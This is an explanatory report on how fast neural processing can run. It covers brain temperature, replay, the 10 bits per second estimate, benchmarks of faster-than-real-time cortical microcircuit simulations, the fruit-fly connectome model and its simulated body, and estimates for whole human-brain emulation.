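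A faster brain would also produce more heat. If each spike used the same energy, a brain running at twice the speed would give off 40 watts instead of 20. Even ordinary activity can warm the brain noticeably. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* describes experiments in which food, company or a pinch on the tail warmed animals' brains sooner, and by more, than their arterial blood. This suggests that the extra heat came from the brain.

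So warming can speed up a human brain by perhaps a tenth or a quarter, but not by much more. This limit applies to heating living tissue, and the same processes might or might not be able to run faster in something else. Banerjee and colleagues cite evidence that the timing of the finch's song depends mainly on how fast spikes travel along axons within HVC, and the song has the same Q10 as the axons, about 1.3. That process has a faster substitute, because electrical wires carry signals over a million times faster than axons do.

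### Replay

Some sequences of brain activity can run much faster than usual with no change in temperature. A rat's hippocampus, a structure needed for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When it later rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire in the same order, or in reverse, in a fraction of the time. Neuroscientists call this replay.

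According to the review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a typical replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so it covers two to six seconds of running. In 2009, Davidson and colleagues recorded from rats on a track about 10 metres long to find out whether the brain also replays longer runs. The rats' brains replayed long runs at about 8 metres a second, 20 times the speed of a rat moving at 40 centimetres a second.

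Replay in the cortex is less compressed. In 2007, Euston and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of rats that repeated a sequence task, and found that patterns of activity from the task returned six to seven times faster during sleep. They suggested that the brain may be able to process information much faster when it doesn't have to keep pace with behaviour. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* gives a range of 5 to 10 times for the cortex and says the cause of the compression there is unclear.

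People replay sequences too. In 2019, Liu and colleagues taught volunteers a rule for ordering pictures and then showed them new pictures in a scrambled order. While the volunteers rested, the team recorded their brains' magnetic fields. Activity patterns for the new pictures recurred far faster than the pictures had appeared, in the order the rule implied instead of the order shown. That looks more like thinking than a rat's replay of a corridor does, since the volunteers had never seen the pictures in that order.

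The factor of 20 describes one kind of replay, and not all replay is fast. During REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams, replay runs at close to natural speed. The finches' sleeping brains replayed fragments of song at 96% of singing speed. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) reported in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* that the hippocampus can also replay journeys at speeds a rat could reach.

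The 20-fold figure also depends on how fast the rat moved. The original run took several seconds because the rat had to cover the ground. If the rat had moved half as fast, the same replay would count as 40 times faster, even though the replay itself would have taken just as long.

Replay may also contain much less than the original experience. Experimenters decode a series of places or pictures from it, but they have not shown that the rat's noticing, comparing and deciding are replayed too. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, notes that replay may help an animal retrieve memories to guide its next action, or may be an incidental product of existing networks. If animals do use replay to plan, these fast sequences are already part of normal-speed thinking. A rat that takes a second to choose a path may have run through several replays in that time.

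Replay counts against the idea that each sequence of neural activity has one fixed speed. The same cells can fire in the same order at very different rates, at normal body temperature and with the same synapses. Nobody has found anything similar for a whole train of reasoning.

### Ten bits a second

If the brain can run through a journey in a fifth of a second, it is odd that people act so slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

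Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, because a reader can often guess what comes next. With five characters to a word, the typist's rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers could explain this, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second with almost no movement required. Champions at memorising digits or decks of cards take in 5 to 18 bits a second.

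The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits a second that a whole person transmits. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell, a light detector in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. They call the gap between the eye's rate and the whole person's possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about as much as the whole person.

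Zheng and Meister consider several reasons to doubt the low figure. Stories of photographic memory would contradict it, but people with such memories ought to win every memory contest, and the actual winners perform at around 10 bits a second. The pair also argue that our feeling of seeing a whole scene in rich detail is an illusion, since our vision is sharp only near the centre of our gaze and we look wherever we want detail. They concede that nobody can directly test whether the brain unconsciously absorbs information faster than behaviour can reveal.

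The more serious issue is that the two figures are counted differently. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the figure for human output includes only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder, blinking or twitching an unrelated muscle does not. The figure for the eye includes every distinguishable signal from a cone, whether or not the person has any use for it. Some of the enormous gap between the figures comes from comparing a filtered output with an unfiltered input.

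The rate is also a poor measure of how fast someone is thinking. Suppose a chess player spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves. The choice carries about 4.9 bits, so the player's rate is 0.008 bits a second, over a thousand times lower than the typist's. This doesn't mean the typist thinks a thousand times faster, because most of the player's work went into considering moves they didn't play, and the estimate doesn't count that work.

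Even so, human thought does seem to have a bottleneck. People can follow only one conversation at a party, and Zheng and Meister report that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. A lack of neurons is probably not the cause. Researchers have simulated a simple decision with only 2,000 model neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister speculate that brains first evolved to steer an animal through one place at a time, and that abstract thought inherited this restriction. They say no one has identified the part of the brain that imposes it.

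If every process ran ten times faster, the bottleneck would survive in one sense, since a person who can pursue only one train of thought at a time would still be limited to one. But each train of thought would finish in a tenth of the time. With equally fast fingers, the typist would produce 1,200 words a minute, or 100 bits a second. The eye's capacity would also rise tenfold, so the ratio between the two would stay the same. All this holds whatever causes the bottleneck, provided that the cause is among the processes that speed up.

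Speeding up the brain's connections to the outside world would do much less. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims to create a high-bandwidth link between brains and computers because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well. They don't think the limit applies to machines, though. Once people no longer drive, they write, engineers could rebuild the roads for vehicles that process thousands of bits a second, and people should then stay off them.

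## A small piece of cortex simulated faster than real time

Heat soon injures living brain tissue, but a simulation of that tissue can run as fast as its hardware and software allow. Researchers have measured this speed most thoroughly for a model published by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann in 2014, which represents the tissue under one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to run the model faster. Computers at first took several minutes to simulate one second of activity, but by 2023 a purpose-built machine could do it in a twentieth of a second.

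### The model

The model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or nearly 3,900 per neuron. The neurons form four layers, each with one population that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. Potjans and Diesmann combined the results of about a dozen experimental studies to estimate how likely neurons in each population are to connect with those in every other. The program then draws individual connections at random using these probabilities, so the model does not reproduce the wiring of any real animal.

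Earlier modellers often saved computing power by leaving out some neurons and synapses, which can change how a network behaves. The 2014 model has realistic numbers of both, and it soon became the standard speed test for brain simulators.

Its neurons are of a simple type called leaky integrate-and-fire. The voltage V of each one obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I,

where E is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. The neuron that took 13.9 milliseconds to reach its threshold, in the earlier example of time rescaling, was of this type. After each spike, V drops to a reset value and stays there briefly. Each spike that arrives from another neuron makes the current jump by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The jump then fades exponentially.

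### What happens in one time step

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a second of biological time takes 10,000 steps. Simulators once commonly used steps of 1 millisecond, but those are too long to capture the short delays along local axons.

At each step, the machine updates every neuron's current and voltage. This takes little computation because the equations have an exact solution. For instance, if a current fades with a time constant of 0.5 milliseconds, the machine multiplies it by e^(−0.1/0.5), or about 0.82. A similar formula gives the new voltage.

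Delivering the spikes is harder. For each neuron, the machine stores a list of outgoing connections, with the strength and delay of each. When a neuron fires, the machine fetches its list and adds each connection's strength to the target neuron's buffer, in the slot for the time step when the spike will arrive. If ten spikes are due to reach a neuron in the same step, the buffer needs to hold only the sum of their strengths. Once that step has passed, the machine reuses the slot for a later step.

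Ten seconds of biological time produce about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, or about 25 spikes and 96,000 synaptic events per time step. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The lists take up a couple of gigabytes, far more than fits in the fast memory on most chips. Much of the work is therefore fetching data.

### How the real-time factor fell

The table gives selected results from Senk and colleagues, with the year of journal publication. Lower real-time factors are faster.

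| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | Cluster of 12 computers | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | One GPU (Tesla V100) | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with new software | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | One GPU (Titan RTX) | 0.70 | no figure |
| 2022 | Two computers with 128 cores each | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
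| 2023 | One GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, with 35 programmable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The 2018 cluster ran NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking networks. The researchers had 32 computers available, but the simulation ran fastest on 12.

SpiNNaker, a machine with many small, low-power processors, did much worse at first, even though its designers had built it to simulate spiking networks in real time. They had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The software also distributed the neurons across the processors in a way that suited the model poorly.

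A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, made SpiNNaker twenty times faster without changing its chips, although they used twelve circuit boards instead of six. According to Senk and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the review, the main bottleneck was processing incoming spikes, so the new software divided that work among processors running in parallel. The team also changed the neurons' starting voltages, because too many neurons had begun above threshold and fired together in the first step. SpiNNaker then completed every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds for 12 hours.

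Simulations on GPUs and ordinary processors got faster through both newer chips and better programs, and the reviewers could not separate the two effects. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2020) reported a factor of 1.06, close to real time, on a gaming card. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.67 on one conventional computer with 128 processor cores. Adding a second computer lowered the factor to 0.53, which is only about 26% faster.

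The next big gains in speed came from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022) ran the model at four times real-time speed on the INC-3000, an IBM machine with 432 FPGAs. The circuits regenerated each neuron's connections from a stored random seed when needed, which avoided fetching long lists from memory.

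Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, then reached twenty times real time with 35 FPGA boards. Each board has ten circuits dedicated to updating neurons, and each circuit updates 255 neurons in about 1.5 microseconds. The neurons' voltages and input buffers stay on the chip, and the circuits read the synapse lists from a separate memory without going through a processor. Every board has a cable to each of the others in its row and column, so a message can reach any board in at most two hops. At each step, a board waits only for the boards it is cabled to, whereas in some other machines all the boards wait for the slowest one.

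The record still stood in July 2026, when 0.05 was the fastest entry on the PD14 model documentation's *Performance benchmarking* page, where the model's maintainers collect new results. Schoefmann, Finkbeiner and Kunkel (2025) came closest with *Accelerated cortical microcircuit simulations on massively distributed memory*, presented at a conference. They ran the full model 15 times faster than real time, a factor of about 0.067, on commercial AI chips from Graphcore. These chips spread their memory among many processors, which shortens the distance data has to travel. They say that storing synaptic strengths less precisely would make the simulation even faster.

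Others have tried to beat real time with less equipment. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) achieved a factor of 0.79 on a single FPGA, and *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) achieved 0.83 on two, with a design that can be extended by adding more FPGAs. Software changes alone are also still producing gains. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of NEST on the same supercomputer and found that the newer one cut the model's running time by 60%. Its developers had reduced the number of points at which parts of the program had to wait for one another.

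These results count against Heninger's remark that silicon chips would run a model of neurons extremely slowly, at least for neurons as simple as these. They also partly support premise 2, that the brain's architecture is unlike a digital computer's, because conventional computers, which keep most of their memory apart from their processors, handle this model inefficiently. The two fastest digital machines put more memory next to the circuits that use it, which makes them a little more like a brain, but they are still digital.

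### One microsecond per step

Each step covers 100 microseconds of biological time, so at a real-time factor of 0.05 the machine has 5 microseconds to compute each step. At a factor of 0.01, or a hundred times real-time speed, it has 1 microsecond.

The steps have to happen in order because some of the model's spikes reach their targets after a single time step, and the machine can't safely begin the next step until it has delivered them. Simulating one biological second therefore takes at least 10,000 consecutive steps, however much hardware is available. To run a hundred times faster than the brain, a machine has to shorten a 0.1-millisecond axon delay to 1 microsecond.

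That is about as long as one message takes to travel between two computers. Senk and colleagues give a delay of 5 microseconds for an older version of InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. Even on the modern network, the delay alone would take up half the time available for communication and calculation.

A program that runs on one GPU avoids the network but has another delay. Each time it launches a new piece of work on the GPU, it loses at least 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, the program behind the 2023 GPU result in the table, makes four launches per time step:

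4 × 2.5 microseconds = 10 microseconds

10 microseconds ÷ 100 microseconds = 0.1

Even if the GPU did its calculations instantly, GeNN could not get much below a factor of 0.1 without making fewer launches.

Kauth and colleagues measured similar delays on neuroAIx. A single board simulating a few neurons that never fired took 0.755 microseconds per step. Spreading the network over two boards added 0.794 microseconds, because each had to wait for a message from the other. When all 35 boards simulated a network of 77 neurons, they ran only 34 times faster than real time. The full model has a thousand times as many neurons, yet it ran 20 times faster than real time. So about 3 of the 5 microseconds in each step of the full model are overhead that remains even when there is almost nothing to calculate.

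These delays are longer than physics requires. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, and the neuroAIx boards sit together in one laboratory. Most of the delay comes from the electronics that encode, transmit and check each message. The delay limits present machines, but better electronics could shorten it.

### The case for a factor of 0.01

Senk and colleagues think dedicated hardware could plausibly run the model a hundred times faster than real time. They base this estimate on the chip industry's process nodes, which label successive generations of manufacturing technology by a length in nanometres. The number of transistors that fit in a given area grows roughly with the inverse square of this length. If a simulator can use all the extra transistors in parallel, halving the length should make it run four times as fast.

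Results on ordinary processors and GPUs have roughly followed this trend. If they continue to do so, the reviewers expect even a factor of 0.1 to be difficult without much better algorithms. SpiNNaker and neuroAIx have more room to improve because they use older chips. SpiNNaker reached a factor of 1 with 130-nanometre technology, and neuroAIx reached 0.05 with 28-nanometre technology. Applying the same rule to both gives

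SpiNNaker at 13 nanometres: 1 × (13/130)² = 0.01

neuroAIx at 12.5 nanometres: 0.05 × (12.5/28)² ≈ 0.01

The fastest GPU in the table already uses 5-nanometre technology, so neither projection depends on chips that nobody can make.

The weakness of this reasoning is that neuroAIx spends most of each step on delays that extra transistors would not remove. The reviewers themselves call a suitable communication design critical. These delays could also be reduced somewhat. Kauth and colleagues note that newer FPGAs have transceivers, the circuits that send and receive messages, up to eight times faster than theirs. If the 3 microseconds of overhead shrank by that much, about 0.4 microseconds would remain, which fits within the 1-microsecond limit. But faster transceivers would shorten only part of the overhead.

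A factor of 0.01 is therefore a reasonable engineering target, though the best digital result is still five times slower. The analogue system BrainScaleS has already run a reduced version of the model far faster than that.

### Simple neurons and fixed synapses

A defender of the argument could reply that the simulated neurons are too simple for their speed to matter. The model treats each neuron as a single point, with none of a real neuron's branches.

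Heittmann and colleagues also tried more complicated point neurons, whose equations have no exact solution, and the simulation slowed by no more than a few percent. This fits Harms's argument that a machine can often do the extra arithmetic inside a neuron in parallel.

Finer time steps would make the simulation much slower. If a more detailed neuron required steps of 0.001 milliseconds, and the machine still took 5 microseconds to compute each one, the simulation would run five times slower than real time.

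The synapses in these speed tests never change, so the simulated tissue learns nothing. This is a serious omission because learning is one of the main reasons to want faster simulations. According to *Building on models*, a report from a symposium on the 2014 model, neuroscientists told the engineers behind neuroAIx that they needed faster simulations to study long-term plasticity. Learning can take hours or days, and at a factor of 0.05, a day of biological time would take 72 minutes. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations side by side is often no substitute, because researchers need the result of one experiment to decide on the next.

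With plasticity, every synaptic event takes more work, because the machine has to calculate how much the synapse should change, often from the time between two spikes, and then write the new strength to memory. Plasticity also rules out some shortcuts. A machine that regenerates its connections from a random seed doesn't store them, so it can't keep changes in their strength. Kauth and colleagues stored every synapse individually for this reason. The reviewers expect simulations with plasticity to run more slowly than the table suggests.

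The tests of accuracy are also fairly loose. Tiny rounding differences can make a neuron fire one time step early or late, and the disturbance spreads until two machines produce entirely different spikes. Researchers therefore compare statistics, such as how often neurons fire, how irregularly they fire, and how closely pairs fire together. In 15 minutes of biological time, neuroAIx produced 222,545,972 spikes and NEST produced 221,532,831, a difference of about 0.5%. Two versions of the model with different random connections can differ by more than 1%.

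Matching statistics are enough to show that the fast and slow machines are simulating the same kind of activity, but they are much weaker evidence that either could reproduce a particular thought. Senk and colleagues describe a study in which researchers set every synapse of a given type to the average strength for that type, and the measures of correlated firing stayed the same. A simulation could therefore pass that test even if it lost the differences between individual synapses that store what a person has learned.

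The model doesn't perform a task either. In many of the speed tests, including the record run, its neurons receive a constant current in place of signals from the rest of the brain, and they fire irregularly at realistic rates. The machines have sped up only the background activity of a simplified piece of cortex.

### Energy per synaptic event

Energy use has fallen as speed has risen. Between 2018 and 2023, the energy per synaptic event fell by a factor of about 200, from 9.9 microjoules on the cluster to 0.048 on neuroAIx. One reason is that hardware often draws a lot of power even when idle. The neuroAIx boards use almost as much power when idle as when simulating, so finishing sooner saves energy.

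The whole neuroAIx machine draws about 929 watts. It simulated 15 minutes of biological time in about 44 seconds, using roughly 41,000 joules for 860 billion synaptic events, or 48 billionths of a joule per event. Lindqvist and Podobas have since reduced the energy per event to 21 billionths of a joule with their single FPGA.

The brain uses far less energy, with estimates ranging from 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). By these estimates, neuroAIx needs between about 60,000 and 2.5 million times as much energy as the brain for each event. It still ran faster than real time because 929 watts is easy to supply for a simulation of one square millimetre of cortex. Energy becomes a much greater obstacle as the amount of simulated tissue grows.

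### Why larger networks run slower

Researchers have joined many such pieces into a model of the macaque visual system. It covers 32 areas of cortex, each with its own adapted version of the 2014 network. Several of the programs that simulate one square millimetre in real time or faster can also run this larger model, but Senk and colleagues report that they run it much slower than real time.

In principle, twice as many neurons on twice as many chips could run at the same speed, since each chip would have the same number of neurons to update. Kauth and colleagues tested this by giving each board 1,929 neurons and increasing the number of boards from 8 to 30. The speed stayed close to 20 times real time but trended slightly downward. They considered the machine too small to settle the question and expect their current method of sending spikes to fail on much larger machines.

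neuroAIx sends every spike to every board, so each board receives more spikes as the network grows, even if each neuron keeps the same number of connections. Each neuron's synapse list is also split across more boards. A neuron with 3,880 targets has about 111 on each of 35 boards, but it would have only about one on each of 3,500 boards. Every board would still have to look up every spike, and each lookup includes a fixed wait for the memory, however short the list is. Sending spikes only to the boards that need them would avoid much of this work.

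Distance is the other difficulty, because messages in a larger machine pass through more boards or switches, and each one adds a delay. Vogelsang and colleagues found that as they spread the newer version of NEST over more computers, communication between the computers became a bigger bottleneck than delivering spikes within each one.

The brain's delays make this problem less severe, because spikes between distant areas also take longer to arrive in living tissue. If a spike needs 5 milliseconds to reach another area, a machine running a hundred times faster than the brain has 50 microseconds to deliver it. At about 0.8 microseconds per hop, the message could pass through around 60 boards and still arrive on time. Only neurons with very short connections have to exchange spikes at every step, and those can be placed close together. But in a machine with thousands of boards that connect only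 to their neighbours, some messages would need too many hops, as Kauth and colleagues found in earlier work. They proposed adding direct links between distant boards, much as long axons connect distant parts of the brain.

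## Whole brains as programs: the fly and the human

The simulated square millimetre of cortex runs fast, but its wiring is random and it performs no task. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, less than twice as many as the simulation, and biologists have mapped its connections in detail. Such a map, called a connectome, leaves out most of what happens inside each cell, so the fly is a good test of premise 3. If a computer can't run an architecture that isn't fully understood, a program built from little more than a wiring map shouldn't do anything a fly does.

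### One rule for every neuron

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, built from FlyWire, a connectome reconstructed from electron-microscope images. The program uses the number of synapses that each of 127,400 neurons makes onto every other neuron. It also uses a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, which determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

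Every neuron then follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, a version of the one in the cortex model. With v for the voltage in millivolts above rest, g for the input from other neurons, and time in milliseconds, the rule is

dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

When v passes 7, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches its targets 1.8 milliseconds later and raises g in each of them by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or lowers it by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory. The team took the other values from earlier studies, so 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter.

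A single spike arriving through n excitatory synapses raises g by 0.275n. Solving the two equations shows that v peaks about 9 milliseconds later, at roughly 16% of the increase in g. One spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Most neurons need several spikes arriving close together to fire.

All the model's neurons are silent until stimulated. Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and looked for activity in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

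### Which predictions held

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The team bred flies in which a light could switch on one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 moved the proboscis.

Some correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not when the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, activating the neurons likewise reduced feeding on weak sugar solution but did not stop feeding on strong solution.

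The model also did well on grooming, which uses a different circuit. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron in the model, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the effect of the second group.

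The model also made some wrong predictions. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical messengers whose effects the model leaves out. The model also ignores direct electrical contacts between neurons, hunger, and other internal states. These gaps in knowledge caused identifiable mistakes, but the program still ran and got most of the tested predictions right.

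### Where the 91% comes from

In March 2026, Michael Andregg of the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that the company had connected this brain model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure that is easy to misread.

The number matches one in the 2024 article, where Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. The predictions were about which neurons respond to a stimulus, which can trigger a movement, and which the fly needs to make that movement. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour, and it dates from before the model had a body.

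The figure also depends heavily on the test of 106 cell types, where "no effect" was usually the right answer. Only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87%). The model was right for 101 (95%). That result is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Human Progress's *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Without that test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a program with one free parameter.

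### A simulated body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the brain and body work together. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. When a leg touches virtual sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons, calculates the brain's response, and simulates the body for 15 milliseconds. The body's new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. In the demonstration, the fly finds food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats.

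Much of the simulated fly's movement, though, comes from outside the brain model. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and Eon uses only a handful of them, for actions such as turning and grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The simulated fly's visual neurons are active but have little influence on its behaviour. Eon's team warn against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

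Newer maps could help modellers replace some of those controllers. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, published that September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Unlike FlyWire, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

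Another team has mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* reports that the neurons that control a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, and that the central brain has a weaker influence. If these local loops produce most actions, as one of the researchers suspects, Eon's trained controllers replace a large part of the fly's own control system.

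### Faster than a living fly

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the 2024 brain model, without a body, on Intel's Loihi 2. The chip is neuromorphic, meaning its circuits work like networks of spiking neurons, but it is still digital. Each chip has 120 usable cores, and each core stores its synapses in its own small memory.

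The fly's connectome was hard to fit into those memories because some of its neurons receive input from over 10,000 others. Many inputs to the same neuron have the same strength, so the team let them share a single memory entry. This reduced the largest number of entries for one neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole connectome fitted on 12 chips.

The table gives real-time factors for the sugar experiment and for tests in which every neuron fires randomly at a set average rate. Brian 2 is the ordinary simulation program that Shiu and colleagues used.

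| | Sugar experiment | 1 spike per second | 5 spikes per second | 10 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| Loihi 2, steps of 0.1 milliseconds | 0.054 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Loihi 2, steps of 1 millisecond | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

In the sugar experiment, the simulation ran 19 times faster than a living fly's brain, or 81 times faster with the coarser steps. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. The chips have to deliver every spike, so the simulation slows as activity rises, and at an average of 10 spikes a second it ran slower than real time.

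People have already run a partly understood brain faster than it runs in life, though they sped up only a taste response, with almost no activity in the rest of the brain.

### The world has to speed up too

A brain connected to a body can't get ahead of it. In Eon's model, the brain and body take turns, so their computing times add up. If b is the brain's real-time factor and p is that of the simulated body and its surroundings, the fly as a whole has a factor of

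b + p.

If Eon's fly had a brain that ran at Loihi's 0.054 and its physics simulation ran in real time, the total would be 1.054, slightly slower than a living fly. Even an infinitely fast brain would only reduce the total to 1. To run the fly ten times faster than life, b + p must equal 0.1, so with this brain the physics would have to run at 0.046, about 22 times faster than real time. That may be feasible in a simulated world, but a robot fly in a real kitchen could not get below 1, because the physical processes around it would still happen at their usual speed.

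The same applies to a human emulation, though a person working on a proof needs less input from the outside world than a fly looking for food. Some input is probably still necessary. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) notes that brains function poorly when deprived of sensation or movement. Researchers disagree about whether an emulated person would need a close copy of the original body or just an adequate one. Either way, the body would have to speed up along with the brain.

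### How much computing a human brain needs

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain differ by a factor of a million, partly because researchers were answering different questions.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to do what the brain does. This allows a machine to reach the same results by methods that need less computation. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one spike a second, and each spike takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports that estimates in the literature range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses 10¹⁶, but stresses that a computer of that size would not necessarily reproduce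 a human mind.

Imitating the brain's biology takes much more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for a model in which each neuron has five compartments, each with its own voltage, and synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 for about 10²¹, because he thought a great deal of computation happens inside each neuron.

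These estimates are a better guide to how much hardware an emulation would need than to how fast it could run, because a machine may be able to do much of the extra work in parallel.

### The largest simulations so far

The closest anyone has come to running a whole human brain is a simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai, published in a journal in 2024. The preprint, *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), describes a network of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 GPUs in 1-millisecond time steps. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. People often quote a speed of 1/120 of real time, which is the slowest of the three.

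Most of the other runs in the table come from the survey in the same preprint.

| Simulation | Neurons | Time step (milliseconds) | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-sized cerebellum, Shoubu supercomputer | 1 billion | 1 | 0.78 |
| Cortical network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 0.1 | 2,481 |
| Larger cortical network, K computer | 6.04 billion | 0.1 | 322 |
| Network based on macaque wiring, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 1 | 388 |
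| Human-sized cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 0.1 | 416 |
| Whole human brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 1 | 65 to 119 |

Only the cat-sized cerebellum model ran faster than real time. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a regular, repeating structure, which makes it easier to divide among processors. Lu and colleagues found that wiring also affected the speed of their own model. A smaller version ran much faster when they connected each region only to two neighbours than when they used realistic long-range connections.

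The Fudan simulation was slow because of the number of synaptic events it had to process. Message delays of a few microseconds cannot explain steps that took between 65 and 119 milliseconds each. At 7 spikes a second, the network produces about 335 trillion synaptic events per biological second, and each GPU handled roughly 370 million of them per second of clock time. The gaming card that simulated the square millimetre of cortex in 2023 handled about 3.6 billion. If all 14,012 GPUs had worked at that rate, a biological second would have taken about 7 seconds. Better chips and programs could close much of the gap, but 14,012 of those gaming cards still wouldn't reach real time.

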